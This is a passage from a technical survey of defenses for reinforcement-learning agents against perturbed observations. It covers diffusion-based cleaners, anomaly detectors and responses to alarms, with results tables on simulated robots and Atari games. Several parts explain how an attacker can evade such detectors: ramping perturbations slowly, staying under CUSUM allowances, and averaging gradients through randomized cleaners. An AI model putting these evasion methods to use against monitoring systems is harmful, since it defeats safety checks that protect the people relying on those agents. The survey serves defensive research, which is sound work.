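Ordinary training tends to make λ too large. During training, the history comes from the dataset and has no errors, so the network learns to rely on it heavily. At run time the history contains errors, but the network still gives it the same weight.

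Yang and Xu's solution is to train the network on its own reconstructions. They start from the goal of making the true states likely under the model along a whole trajectory, and simplify it to a sum of noise-prediction errors. In the notation used earlier for diffusion models, where z is the added noise and n is the network's prediction of it, the loss for a stretch of M steps is

‖n(xₜ, aₜ₋₁, true history) − zₜ‖² + Σₘ ‖n(xₘ, aₘ₋₁, reconstructed history) − zₘ‖²

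Here x is a state with added noise, and the sum runs over the M − 1 steps after t. After each step, the program uses the predicted noise to reconstruct the state in a single calculation, and adds the result to the history for the next step. With M = 6 and a history of four states, the last two terms use a history made entirely of reconstructions. This penalizes the network for relying on the history more than the history's accuracy justifies. With M = 1, the sum disappears, leaving the ordinary loss.

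Yang and Xu compared different values of M on Hopper, a one-legged robot, with expert data. With M = 1, errors accumulated severely, and this worsened as training went on. Performance improved as M rose to 6, then leveled off. In one episode with noise of standard deviation 0.10, the M = 6 version made occasional errors but recovered, while the ordinarily trained version's estimates drifted far from the true trajectory. The M = 6 version chose the actions for both, so the ordinary version drifted even though its mistakes never affected the robot.

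### Tests on simulated robots

Yang and Xu tested DMBP on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, using recorded data from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark. D4RL scores are scaled so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. The "expert" data come from a well-trained agent, and the "medium-replay" data were recorded while a weaker one was being trained. They paired DMBP with five offline learning methods: BCQ, CQL, TD3+BC, Diffusion QL and RORL. RORL is itself a trained defense that smooths the policy and its Q-values. For a given dataset, the same DMBP worked with all five policies. Each score is averaged over five saved versions of the policy, with 20 episodes each.

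Under random Gaussian noise, DMBP raised the score in 57 of 60 comparisons, but the gains varied widely. With expert data on Walker2d, noise of standard deviation 0.15 cut TD3+BC's score from 110.7 to 9.2, and DMBP restored it to 107.5. With expert data on HalfCheetah, noise of 0.10 cut Diffusion QL's score from 92.9 to 3.3, and DMBP raised it only to 39.8.

Yang and Xu also tested uniform random noise and two attacks, MAD (described earlier) and minimum-Q, which looks for the observation with the lowest Q-value. The table shows MAD results for two of the five policies.

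| Robot and data | Noise limit | Diffusion QL, no attack | MAD | MAD with DMBP | RORL, no attack | MAD | MAD with DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, expert | 0.05 | 92.9 | 4.3 | 62.9 | 108.5 | 14.1 | 54.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 0.10 | 47.7 | 22.3 | 34.5 | 66.7 | 22.5 | 62.3 |
| Hopper, expert | 0.05 | 104.9 | 36.8 | 37.1 | 110.4 | 36.6 | 59.0 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 0.10 | 95.7 | 9.9 | 38.3 | 103.1 | 51.6 | 97.5 |
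| Walker2d, expert | 0.10 | 109.6 | 36.6 | 88.2 | 104.8 | 61.9 | 83.8 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 0.15 | 93.1 | 7.2 | 66.1 | 88.7 | 81.9 | 90.5 |

DMBP raised the score in 84 of 90 comparisons across uniform noise and both attacks, including all 30 under MAD. Four of the six exceptions involved RORL. The largest drop was on Hopper with expert data under the minimum-Q attack, where RORL scored 79.8 without DMBP and 59.4 with it, though the standard deviations were 32.7 and 22.1.

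RORL and DMBP worked best together on the medium-replay data, where for all three robots the combination under attack scored close to what RORL scored without an attack. A defender can therefore benefit from combining a trained defense with a cleaner. The results with expert data were weaker, perhaps because an expert rarely stumbles, so DMBP has few examples of how the robot moves after a bad action has thrown it off course.

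The attacks partly accounted for DMBP. At each step, the attacker drew 20 random observations within the noise limit, ran each through DMBP, and kept the one whose cleaned version did the most harm. But 20 samples are a very weak search, since HalfCheetah's observation has 17 numbers and the set of allowed perturbations therefore has 131,072 corners alone. The attacker also chose each observation for its immediate effect and did not plan to corrupt the history gradually.

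### Missing readings

DMBP can also fill in missing readings, for example when a sensor has failed. It starts with random values for them and runs 100 reverse steps. At each step, it takes the missing values from the network and sets the known values to their actual readings, plus noise to match that stage of the process. It then adds back a little noise and repeats the step several times to make the missing values consistent with the known ones.

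Yang and Xu removed one to five of the robot's readings from the second step of each episode onward. Hopper has 11 readings, and the other two robots have 17. They tested removing each reading on its own and 30 random groups of each larger size, with 10 episodes per choice. With medium-replay data, CQL and RORL lost little of their normal score when DMBP filled in the missing readings.

This test shows how much information the history contains, but the program has to be told which readings are missing. An attacker who falsifies a reading doesn't reveal which one. If the agent could identify the affected sensor, it could discard the false reading and have DMBP estimate the true one.

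### Tests on driving and Pong

Sun and colleagues later tested DMBP with a four-step history on policies trained with PPO. They perturbed the observations with MAD in a highway-driving simulator and with PGD at 1/255 in Pong.

| Condition | Highway, PPO alone | Highway, with DMBP | Pong, PPO alone | Pong, with DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 23.3 | 22.5 | 21 | 21 |
| MAD (Highway) or PGD (Pong) | 2.7 | 16.8 | -21 | 20.8 |

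On the highway, DMBP recovered about 70% of the return lost to the attack. Without an attack, it reduced the return little or not at all, since the difference between 23.3 and 22.5 is far smaller than the standard deviations of about 9. The Pong result shows that the method also works on screen images, but not that it is better than the several trained defenses that also win every point at 1/255. Realistic false scenes damage DMBP's performance much more than either of these attacks.

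### Constant shifts

In the simplified error model, reconstruction removes random noise much better than a constant shift, so testing with random noise alone would miss this weakness. With g = 1 and λ = 0.9, noise that is independent at each step mostly cancels out, and the reconstruction error has only about 23% of the noise's standard deviation. If the attacker instead shifts every observation by the same amount, the error starts at 10% of the shift, passes 65% after ten steps and approaches the full amount. The exact belief set has a similar problem, because a constant shift gives it no new information.

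Ada, Martius and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments*, tested DMBP on shifts that came from real-world time series rather than an attacker and usually stayed fixed for a whole episode. Because DMBP was not designed for such shifts, they first subtracted a forecast of the shift, based on earlier episodes, and then used DMBP to correct what remained. In four of six navigation and manipulation tasks, adding DMBP to the forecast lowered the average score. In the larger of two point mazes, it raised the average score from 7.1 to 12.1, but their own method, FORL, reached 38.8.

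FORL's diffusion model receives the changes between successive observations instead of the observations themselves. A constant shift cancels out of these changes, so they show how far the agent moved. For example, if an agent moves north for three steps and then hits a wall, it must have started three steps south of a wall. An attacker with a budget of ε could disrupt FORL by varying the shift, making each apparent movement wrong by up to 2ε.

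### Observations that are both incomplete and noisy

DMBP learns from complete, clean states. *Learning Causal States Under Partial Observability and Perturbation* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2025) addresses a harder setting in which the agent receives only noisy observations that omit part of the state. Its method, CaDiff, trains on these observations alongside the policy. (This is a different group from the Li and colleagues who developed CAR-DQN.)

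A diffusion model trained in the ordinary way on noisy data would learn to generate noisy data. CaDiff avoids this by assuming that each observation is already δ steps into the forward process. If the full process has K steps, the program adds only K − δ steps of noise but removes K. The δ extra reverse steps are meant to remove the noise that was in the observation from the start. Part of the training also uses an estimate of the clean input:

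x̂₀ = ( x_δ − √(1 − ᾱ_δ) · z ) / √ᾱ_δ

Li and colleagues describe z in this formula as a draw from a normal distribution. Subtracting a fresh random draw would add noise, so the formula makes sense for denoising only if z estimates the noise actually present.

CaDiff also tries to keep only the information that matters for decisions, which Li and colleagues call the causal state. A recurrent network turns the observation into a rough version of this state, and the diffusion model cleans it. To judge how well a causal state ŝ represents an observation o, they use a distance called a bisimulation metric:

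d(ŝ, o) = max over a of [ C_r · W(rewards) + C_s · W(next states) ]

W(rewards) is the Wasserstein distance between the reward distributions predicted from ŝ and from o for action a, and W(next states) is the same distance for the next state. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The constants C_r and C_s weight the two distances. If d is zero, replacing o with ŝ loses no information that affects the reward or the next state.

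Li and colleagues prove a limit on how much the value of the reconstructed causal state can differ from that of the true one. The limit is a weighted sum of four errors, which come from how coarsely the network groups observations and from inaccuracies in its learned distance d, its reward model, and its transition model. With more training data, the last three errors shrink toward zero, but the grouping error remains.

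Like several earlier bounds, this one is very loose. The proof requires C_s to be at least γ, and C_r + C_s to be less than 1. At γ = 0.99, under these conditions, the bound multiplies the transition error by at least 7.9 million, whereas the discounted sum of rewards between 0 and 1 is at most 100. The bound also tightens slowly with more data. With nine state dimensions, three action dimensions and the lowest whole-number level of smoothness, halving its transition error takes about eight million times as much data. The theorem assumes Gaussian noise, so it gives no guarantee against an attacker who chooses the perturbation.

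Li and colleagues tested CaDiff on simulated Ant, Hopper and Walker robots, showing the agent either only positions and angles or only velocities. They added Gaussian noise to both observations and rewards, and trained the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common method for continuous actions. Across the six tasks, CaDiff improved returns by at least 14% over plain SAC and at least 29% over DMBP. These figures imply that DMBP did worse than plain SAC in at least one task, which is unsurprising because DMBP was designed for clean training data.

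Performance under stronger noise depended heavily on the robot. The table gives the return for the best of the three δ values that Li and colleagues tried.

| Task | Noise scale 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, positions | 790.8 | 789.3 | 648.3 |
| Ant, velocities | 573.8 | 615.4 | 538.2 |
| Hopper, positions | 214 | 24.2 | 26.2 |
| Hopper, velocities | 183 | 50.2 | 49.0 |
| Walker, positions | 285.1 | 34.0 | 35.8 |
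| Walker, velocities | 65.4 | 65.2 | 62.3 |

CaDiff's returns change little between noise scales of 0.5 and 1, from which Li and colleagues conclude that it stays stable under high noise. For Hopper and for Walker with positions, however, most of the return was already lost at 0.5. The best δ was 1 in every task at a noise scale of 0.1 and 2 in every task at 0.5, so a defender needs a rough idea of the noise level to choose δ.

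### One reconstruction or a set of possible states

Acting on a single reconstructed state takes less computation than acting on a belief set. The policy runs once per step, needs no retraining, and can use continuous actions, such as motor forces. The maximin rule would have to search over infinitely many such actions and compare each one across every candidate state. Building a belief from several observations also takes a lot of computation, so Belaire and colleagues left most of that work for the future.

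But a single reconstruction does not show how uncertain the agent should be. In the corridor example, a cleaner that averaged the belief set {4, 5, 6} would output cell 5, and the policy would take the fast action even though the agent might be in cell 6.

Averaging works even less well when the possible states are far apart. In one of Ada and colleagues' mazes, the agent's recent movements were consistent with four separate regions, and the average of four such positions might lie inside a wall. FORL therefore generates several candidates and uses its forecast of the shift to choose among them. DMBP also generates 50 candidates, but it averages them and discards the spread. The spread would still understate the uncertainty, because all 50 candidates depend on the same reconstructed history and can cluster around the wrong state if that history is wrong.

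The benefit of considering several possible states instead of one depends on the task. In Sun and Zheng's tests, an agent acting on a single prediction did much worse than the full BP-DQN in the maze, but in Pong, using one cleaned screen worked nearly as well as using four. Yang and Xu's robot tasks are probably more like Pong, since small noise and a known starting state leave only a narrow range of likely postures, and the average of similar postures is usually a reasonable posture too.

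An exact belief set also becomes empty when the observations contradict the agent's model of the environment. DMBP returns a state for any observations, so an agent that relies on it needs a separate test to detect such contradictions.

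## Detecting altered observations and acting after an alarm

A detector gives each observation a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more altered observations but also flags more unaltered ones. After an alarm, a bad response by the agent can do more harm than the attack itself.

### What a 1% false-alarm rate means

Researchers often report how many altered observations a detector catches at a threshold that flags 1% of unaltered ones. Because the agent runs the detector at every step, a 1,000-step episode without an attack averages 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 false alarms. If the alarms are independent, the chance of having none is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. For 95% of such episodes to pass without an alarm, the false-alarm rate per step would have to be about 0.005%, roughly 200 times lower.

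False alarms tend to cluster because neighboring frames look alike. Clustering leaves the average at ten but increases the share of episodes with no false alarms.

False alarms matter most when attacks are rare. Suppose an attacker alters 10 of 1,000 steps, and the detector catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the unaltered steps. The agent then gets nine genuine alarms and about ten false ones, so an alarm is slightly more likely to be false than genuine.

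### Comparing the frame with a prediction

An agent that remembers recent frames and its own actions can predict the next frame before it arrives. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, built a detector on this idea. (They are not the Lin and colleagues who tested image cleaners on shopping pages.) At each step, the agent does the following:

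1. A network predicts the current frame x̂ₜ from the last m frames and actions.
2. The policy computes its action probabilities twice, once for the received frame xₜ and once for x̂ₜ.
3. The program adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. The sum is 0 if they are identical and 2 if they have no action in common.
4. If the sum exceeds a threshold, the agent raises an alarm and acts on x̂ₜ instead of xₜ.

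For example, suppose the policy can move the Pong paddle only up or down, and it moves up with probability 0.9 on the received frame but 0.2 on the predicted one. The absolute differences in the probabilities of the two actions sum to 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4.

Because the method compares actions instead of pixels, a perturbation that leaves the action probabilities unchanged scores zero, and missing it does the agent no harm. The method also needs no examples of attacks. Lin and colleagues trained the predictor for each game on a million ordinary frames, recorded while the agent chose a random action 30% of the time.

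They tested the detector in five Atari games against three attacks limited to 0.003, slightly less than one brightness step. With half of all frames under attack, it compared favorably with three detectors designed for image classifiers. They counted only attacks that changed the agent's action, since the others are not worth catching, and this made the test stricter. But when half the frames are attacked, a larger share of a detector's alarms are correct than when attacks are rare.

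The detector depends on an accurate predictor. In Pong, Lin and colleagues saved the prediction network at six points between 40,000 and 640,000 training iterations, and the more accurate versions detected attacks better. They expect the method to suit games and controlled indoor robotics, where a network can learn to predict the next image, but not open outdoor scenes.

Their attacker knew the policy but not the defense. They suggest two reasons why an attacker who knew both might still struggle. First, the attacker cannot change frames already in the agent's memory, so to fool the predictor at step t it must start the attack up to m steps earlier, which gives the detector more chances to catch the attack. Second, they knew of no frame predictor that an attacker could steer into producing a frame that fools a different network. The first reason is weak against an attacker who may alter every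 observation, as most experiments in this field assume, and they did not test the second.

A more recent detector compares predictions directly with what happened. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) uses DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment, to predict the next n states and the reward. The detector tracks the average error of each prediction and raises an alarm when either error moves more than three standard deviations from its recent average. If the errors followed a normal distribution, each test would give about 2.7 false alarms per 1,000 steps.

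The paper aims to detect changes in a robot or its surroundings, not attacks, but checking the reward could help against attacks too. The reward depends on the true state, so a false observation can lead the agent to expect a reward it doesn't receive. This check works only if the agent still receives untampered rewards after training. An attacker can also exploit the moving average by increasing the perturbation slowly, so that the baseline rises along with the error.

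### Reconstructing normal sequences

A robot's sensor readings follow patterns that a network can learn without predicting the future. Xiong, Eappen and colleagues trained one network to recognize normal sequences of readings and another to repair altered ones, leaving the policy unchanged (*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, 2022).

Both networks are recurrent variational autoencoders. An encoder reads the sequence so far and produces a normal distribution over short codes. The program draws a code z from this distribution, and a decoder tries to rebuild the latest observation from it. The detector's training maximizes

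L_det = E[ log p(sₜ | zₜ, history) ] − KL( q(zₜ | sₜ, history) ‖ prior )

Here q is the encoder's distribution over codes and p is the decoder's distribution over observations. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second keeps the codes close to a prior distribution, whose center the network also learns. All the training data come from normal operation, so the network should rebuild normal readings well and altered ones badly. At run time, the detector raises an alarm if the largest error in any coordinate passes a threshold C:

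‖s̃ₜ − det(s̃ₜ)‖∞ > C

After an alarm, the policy receives the second network's output instead of the observation. This denoiser's objective differs from the detector's in the encoder's input:

L_den = E[ log p′(sₜ | zₜ, history) ] − KL( q′(zₜ | s̃ₜ, history) ‖ prior )

The encoder reads s̃ₜ, which may be altered or normal, while the decoder must produce the true sₜ. The denoiser therefore needs pairs of altered and true observations.

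Attacking a running robot to collect these pairs could make it fall and break. Xiong and colleagues avoid this by recording 10,000 to 20,000 normal trajectories of 1,000 observations each, then attacking the recordings. They use one attack that changes the policy's action as much as possible and one that makes the policy choose an action with a low Q-value. Each can be computed from a single stored observation and the trained networks, so the robot never has to act on the result. A learned attack like the one Zhang and colleagues used on Ant would not work on recordings, because it requires observing what the robot does next.

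The threshold C, however, depends on attacks. Xiong and colleagues tuned it until the detector missed almost no altered observations, then balanced missed detections against false alarms. A new kind of attack might therefore need a different threshold.

### Results on five simulated robots

Xiong and colleagues protected two policies for each of five robots, one trained with PPO and one with TD3, another common method for continuous actions. They tested four attacks. The denoiser had not trained on two of these, a learned attacker and a planner that looks for a harmful sequence of actions and then perturbs the observations to make the policy take them. The defense raised the reward under every attack on every policy. For example, the reward for TD3 on Walker2d under the learned attack rose from 187 to 4,772.

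The table compares the defended policies with the trained defense ATLA. "Worst" is the lowest reward across the four attacks.

| Robot | ATLA, no attack | ATLA, worst | TD3 defended, no attack | TD3 defended, worst | PPO defended, no attack | PPO defended, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,220 | 1,761 | 3,506 | 2,219 | 3,201 | 2,615 |
| Walker2d | 3,819 | 1,430 | 4,712 | 4,005 | 3,980 | 1,393 |
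| HalfCheetah | 6,294 | 4,617 | 8,935 | 8,174 | 7,634 | 3,765 |
| Ant | 5,313 | 3,765 | 5,804 | 2,137 | 5,538 | 1,042 |
| Humanoid | 4,108 | 2,719 | 5,438 | 4,042 | 4,429 | 1,695 |

Xiong and colleagues describe the two approaches as comparable, since their defense has the higher worst-case reward in five of ten comparisons. But the results depend on the policy being defended. The defended TD3 policies beat ATLA on four of the five robots, while the defended PPO policies beat it only on Hopper. The TD3 policies also got higher rewards than the PPO policies without an attack, so part of their advantage may come from the original policy.

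The comparison also favors the detector and denoiser because the attacker they faced in these tests knew only the original policy. ATLA's defense is contained entirely in its policy, so an attacker who knows that policy also knows the defense.

Without an attack, the defended policies kept 91% to 100% of the original reward. The least accurate detector flagged about 5% of normal observations, or roughly 50 in a 1,000-step episode. The robots still performed well because each false alarm only replaces an accurate reading with a slightly less accurate one for one step.

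Under the attack that maximizes the change in action, the denoiser's average error was between 15% and 41% of the perturbation budget. Xiong and colleagues prove that the loss in value is at most a constant times the denoiser's largest error, if the policy's action changes smoothly with its input. This result explains why a better denoiser helps, but the average errors cannot be used in the bound because it depends on the largest error.

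### The test against an informed attacker

Xiong and colleagues then gave the attacker access to both the policy and the denoiser. The attacker targeted the two together while trying to avoid the alarm. Compared with the uninformed attack, the largest drop in reward was 28%, for TD3 on Ant. Reward rose in 23 of the 40 tests, by as much as 63% for TD3 on Hopper.

An informed attacker can always use the uninformed attack, so a well-optimized informed attack should never do worse. Xiong and colleagues attribute the increases to the random codes in both networks and to the difficulty of fooling a detector and a policy at once. The increases also suggest that the search failed to find strong attacks, in which case the defense's true worst-case performance could be much lower.

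The attack's formula may be part of the problem. To avoid an alarm, the attacker should reduce ‖s̃ − det(s̃)‖∞, the quantity that the detector compares with C, and the main text describes this goal. But the formulas in the appendix instead maximize

‖det(s̃) − s‖∞

which is the distance from the detector's reconstruction to the true state. The perturbed observation lies within ε of the true state, so the alarm score is at least this distance minus ε. If ε is 0.15 and the attacker pushes the reconstruction 0.40 away from the true state, the alarm score is at least 0.25. An attacker who follows the appendix can therefore make an alarm more likely. If the experiments used those formulas, they reveal little about how well the detector resists an attacker who tries to avoid it.

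### The curvature of the policy's loss

A detector can also work from a single observation, with no history and no extra network. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, look at how the policy's output changes around the observation. (They call their method the first to detect such attacks in deep reinforcement learning, although Lin and colleagues' paper is six years older.)

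Let a* be the policy's preferred action at the received observation s. Define the loss at a nearby point x as J(x) = −log π(a* | x), which is small where the policy strongly prefers a*. The detector takes a small step η from s and measures how far the loss ends up from a straight-line forecast:

ℒ(s) = J(s + η) − [ J(s) + ∇J(s) · η ]

η = c · sign(∇J(s)) / ‖∇J(s)‖₂

The gradient ∇J(s) gives the slope of the loss at s, and c sets the step size. If J(s) is 0.10 and the slope predicts a rise of 0.05, the predicted loss is 0.15. If the actual loss is 0.12, ℒ is −0.03, so the loss curves downward along this step. For small steps, ℒ is proportional to the curvature, the second-order term in a quadratic approximation of the loss.

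The defender records the mean and standard deviation of ℒ during normal play and raises an alarm when a new value is more than t standard deviations from the mean. Each test takes one gradient calculation and two runs of the policy network.

The method works because the attacker finds the altered observation by optimization. Suppose the attacker minimizes the loss for a chosen wrong action plus a penalty for distance from the true state. At a local minimum of this sum, the loss cannot curve downward more sharply than the penalty curves upward, or a small further change would reduce the sum. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen prove that this puts a lower limit on the curvature of the loss. Normal observations do not come from such an optimization, so the limit does not apply to them. In the tests, ℒ was usually negative for normal frames and clearly higher for attacked ones.

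The theorem can explain only part of the results. It assumes the attacker reaches a local minimum, but the detector worked best against FGSM, which takes a single step and generally does not reach one.

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested six attacks in seven Atari games. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector caught at least 99.4% of FGSM perturbations in every game. It caught between 71.3% and 98.8% of perturbations from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the action. An earlier detector for image classifiers, which measures how random noise changes the odds between classes, caught at most 11.8% of the Carlini–Wagner perturbations.

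They also modified the Carlini–Wagner attack to lower ℒ as part of its search, using up to 30,000 iterations and trying many settings. The table gives detection rates at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Game | Carlini–Wagner | Optimized to avoid detection |
|---|---|---|
| RiverRaid | 91.0% | 65.0% |
| RoadRunner | 98.8% | 84.9% |
| Alien | 94.5% | 44.5% |
| Seaquest | 72.3% | 38.1% |
| Boxing | 85.6% | 71.0% |
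| Pong | 85.0% | 71.2% |
| Robotank | 71.3% | 65.7% |

This adaptive test is more convincing than Xiong and colleagues' because the attacker directly lowers the statistic the alarm uses, and the detection rate falls in every game. However, Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen limited their search to settings that kept at least 90% of the attack's effect. They found that perturbations that were harder to detect changed the agent's action less often, so an attacker willing to give up more of the effect might evade the detector more often.

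Even a 38.1% detection rate per frame can expose a long attack. If detections were independent, ten attacked frames would set off at least one alarm about 99% of the time, and ten unaltered frames about 10% of the time. But an alarm on a single frame helps only on that frame unless the agent remains cautious afterward. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen do not propose a response to an alarm, so their results do not show how much reward the detector would save.

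### Changes that build up over time

A sequence of observations may look suspicious even if each observation looks acceptable on its own. Two simple rules test for this by tracking one number over time, such as a prediction error or the distance between successive frames.

The median-deviation rule sets an alarm threshold using values from normal operation. Suppose these are 8, 9, 10, 11 and 15. Their median is 10, and their distances from it are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 5. The median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 1. It measures the usual spread and is barely affected by the outlier at 15. The version Sun and colleagues used raises an alarm after three consecutive values above the median plus five times the median absolute deviation, a threshold of 15 in this example.

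Requiring three values in a row past the limit greatly reduces false alarms. If 1% of normal values passed the limit independently, three in a row would occur about once in 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. Clustering of these values makes false alarms more frequent. The rule also cannot respond before the third altered step.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, catches smaller shifts that persist. It keeps a running total g:

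gₜ = max( 0, gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − ν − k )

Here eₜ is the new value, ν is its normal average, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The total rises when eₜ exceeds ν + k and falls otherwise, but never below zero. The alarm sounds when g passes a threshold h. Take ν = 10, k = 1.5 and h = 3, with an attack that begins at step 3:

| Step | Value | Value − 11.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | -1.5 | 0 |
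| 2 | 11 | -0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 11 | -0.5 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 13 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 12.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 (alarm) |

No value comes near the median-deviation limit of 15, but CUSUM raises an alarm on the fifth step of the attack. A higher CUSUM threshold h would give fewer false alarms but delay detection.

The allowance k reflects an assumption about the attack. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) uses a more general CUSUM that adds log( g(eₜ) / f(eₜ) ) at each step, where f is the distribution of errors before a change and g the distribution after it. If both are normal with the same spread and the average rises by d, this amounts to setting k = d/2, so an allowance of 1.5 suits a shift of 3. But an attacker chooses the distribution after the change and can keep its average below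 ν + k, so that the total tends to fall back to zero.

In Freeway, Sun and colleagues applied both rules to the Wasserstein distance between successive frames, with k = 1.5 and h = 3 for CUSUM. The two rules gave the same result for every attack. They flagged PGD, MinBest and PA-AD at 15/255, but only MinBest at 1/255. They also missed a one-degree rotation and a slight shift of the screen. Applying the same rotation to every frame hardly changes the distance between successive frames, so this test can miss a constant alteration, much as belief tracking can miss a constant shift.

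The Freeway test has only one detection result per attack and no false-alarm rate, so it is weak evidence about either rule. The rules reliably caught only the large, noisy attacks that DP-DQN's cleaner already handled well in Freeway, and both missed realistic false scenes.

### A comparison of eight detectors

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors on the same agent, a DQN that lands a simulated spacecraft using eight sensor readings. They fitted each detector to 30 normal episodes and tested it on nine kinds of fault, with 20 episodes per kind. The faults were random, not chosen by an attacker. Some altered the recorded readings and others changed how the spacecraft moved. Every fault began at step 166 of a 500-step episode, so an alarm could be at most 334 steps late.

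The table gives averages over all nine faults for the two best detectors and two of the types described above. The ranking score is the chance that a faulty step scores higher than a normal one from the same point in the episode, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the false-alarm column, Mittag and colleagues set the threshold to catch 95% of faulty steps.

| Detector | Ranking score | False alarms at 95% detection | Delay in steps |
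|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble that predicts the next state | 0.874 | 37.8% | 271.9 |
| Statistics of recent readings | 0.839 | 38.4% | 49.2 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 66.8% | 130.3 |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 80.6% | 145.5 |

The best-ranked detector uses several networks that each predict a range of next states from the current state and action. Its score is the distance from the actual next state to the closest prediction. It separates faulty steps from normal ones fairly well but raises the alarm very late, because Mittag and colleagues avoided false alarms by setting its threshold at the highest score seen in held-out normal data. For one fault that exaggerated the spacecraft's movements, the detector had a ranking score of 0.927 but took an average of 297 steps to raise an alarm.

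Detection varied widely between faults, which the averages don't show. Detectors using statistics of recent readings, such as their mean and variation, caught random noise, missing values and scrambled readings almost perfectly and within one step. But no detector did well when the sensors reported real readings several steps late. The best ranking score was 0.697, and catching 95% of the late readings meant also flagging 84.6% of normal ones. Late readings are genuine and arrive in a natural order, so they contain little that a detector could flag, and the same is true of a realistic false scene.

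CUSUM's average result is no better than chance, even though it should suit faults that persist. Its performance depends on which number it accumulates, so it may still work with a better signal. Mittag and colleagues also found that several detectors' scores rise toward the end of normal episodes. One detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart, scored 0.901 when they compared late steps with early ones, but 0.539 when they compared late steps with normal steps from the same time. Comparing the period before an attack with the period after it can therefore make the normal course of a landing look like successful detection.

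### What to do after an alarm

With a 1% false-alarm rate per step, an agent that stops at the first alarm lasts only about 100 steps on average when nobody is attacking. In a 1,000-step task with equal reward at each step, it would lose about 90% of its reward. An attacker could also disable the agent with one obvious alteration. Stopping makes sense for a factory arm that can safely freeze, provided that alarms are very rare, but a car on a highway or a robot in mid-stride may have no safe way to stop.

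A false alarm does much less harm if the agent responds by substituting a prediction or a denoised observation. Ten false alarms then lead to ten actions based on slightly inaccurate states. Xiong and colleagues' robots kept at least 91% of their reward even though some detectors raised several times that many false alarms. In Lin and colleagues' games, acting on the predicted frame preserved much of the reward under attack, while taking a random action after each alarm did not. The agent therefore needs a good replacement for the observation as well as a way to detect that it may have been altered.

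Switching to a cautious policy loses more reward than replacing the suspect observation with a predicted one, but it does not require an accurate prediction. If each alarm turns on the cautious policy for 20 steps, a false-alarm rate of 1% per step keeps it in control for about a sixth of the time when nobody is attacking. The reward lost to false alarms then depends on how much worse the cautious policy performs than the normal one. Switching may achieve nothing if the cautious policy relies on the same false observation, so it needs information that the attacker has not altered or a rule that allows for the alteration.

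The maximin rule over a belief set meets this need in small environments. In Venkatesh and colleagues' grid world, using the rule at every step greatly reduced performance when nobody was attacking. An agent that used it only after an alarm might avoid much of that loss, though Venkatesh and colleagues did not test this. The agent would still have to update the belief set at every step so that the set was ready when an alarm came.

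### Long attacks and lost predictions

Replacing altered frames with predicted ones works best when an attack is short. A predictor that uses the last m frames has m true frames available at the first altered frame, but none after m altered frames in a row.

The program can then feed the predictor either the received frames or its own earlier predictions. If it uses the received frames, the attacker controls the predictor's input. Lin and colleagues found that the difference between the policy's actions on predicted and received frames stayed high throughout attacks of 200 consecutive frames. But their attacker changed each pixel by less than one brightness step and targeted only the policy, so the predictor still received almost correct images. A larger perturbation, or one aimed at the predictor, could distort the predictions more.

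If the program uses its own predictions, the attacker loses this influence. However, errors accumulate, as they can in DMBP, and here no new observation corrects them. Suppose each prediction adds an error of size δ, always in the same direction. After 20 steps, the total error is 20δ if existing errors stay the same size, but about 187δ if they grow by 20% per step, as in the falling-pole example.

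Drift also makes it hard to tell when an attack has ended. Once the predictions are far from the true state, an unaltered observation disagrees with them and sets off another alarm. The agent then rejects the observation that could correct it, and may keep acting on its own predictions indefinitely. A predictor that uses received frames recovers after m unaltered ones, but an agent that uses its own predictions needs another way to recover, such as a second sensor or a limit on how many observations in a row it may reject. However, an attacker who knows that limit can wait until the agent reaches it.

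## Attacks optimized against the whole defended agent

An attacker who knows how a defense works can search for observations that still mislead the agent after denoising and don't trigger the detector. Few of the tests in the earlier sections include such an attacker. Researchers often compute the attack against the policy alone and then run the result through the defense. In image classification, many defenses did well in weak tests but failed against attacks designed for the whole system.

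### How a weak defense can score well

Let π be the policy and D the cleaner. An attack on the bare policy searches for a perturbed observation s̃ that makes π(s̃) a bad action, but the defended agent takes the action π(D(s̃)). A perturbation optimized for π alone is often so fragile that almost any processing disrupts it. A high score against this attack shows that D removes that perturbation, but a different one within the same budget might pass through D and do just as much harm.

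Including D in the attack may not be enough, because cleaning can hide the gradient that many attacks rely on, which is how much the loss changes when each pixel changes. If the cleaner rounds gray levels to a coarser scale, the gradient is zero almost everywhere. If it adds random noise, the gradient differs on every run. If it is a diffusion model with many steps, the attacker must backpropagate through all of them, which takes a lot of memory and can make the gradient vanish or explode.

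None of this removes the harmful observation. Suppose the average slope for some pixel is 1, and the cleaner's randomness adds noise with a standard deviation of 10. A single run then gives the attacker the right direction only 54% of the time, but averaging 100 runs raises this to 84%, and averaging 400 runs raises it to 98%. An attacker who tests the defense with only one run will therefore overestimate its robustness.

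### What a fair test needs

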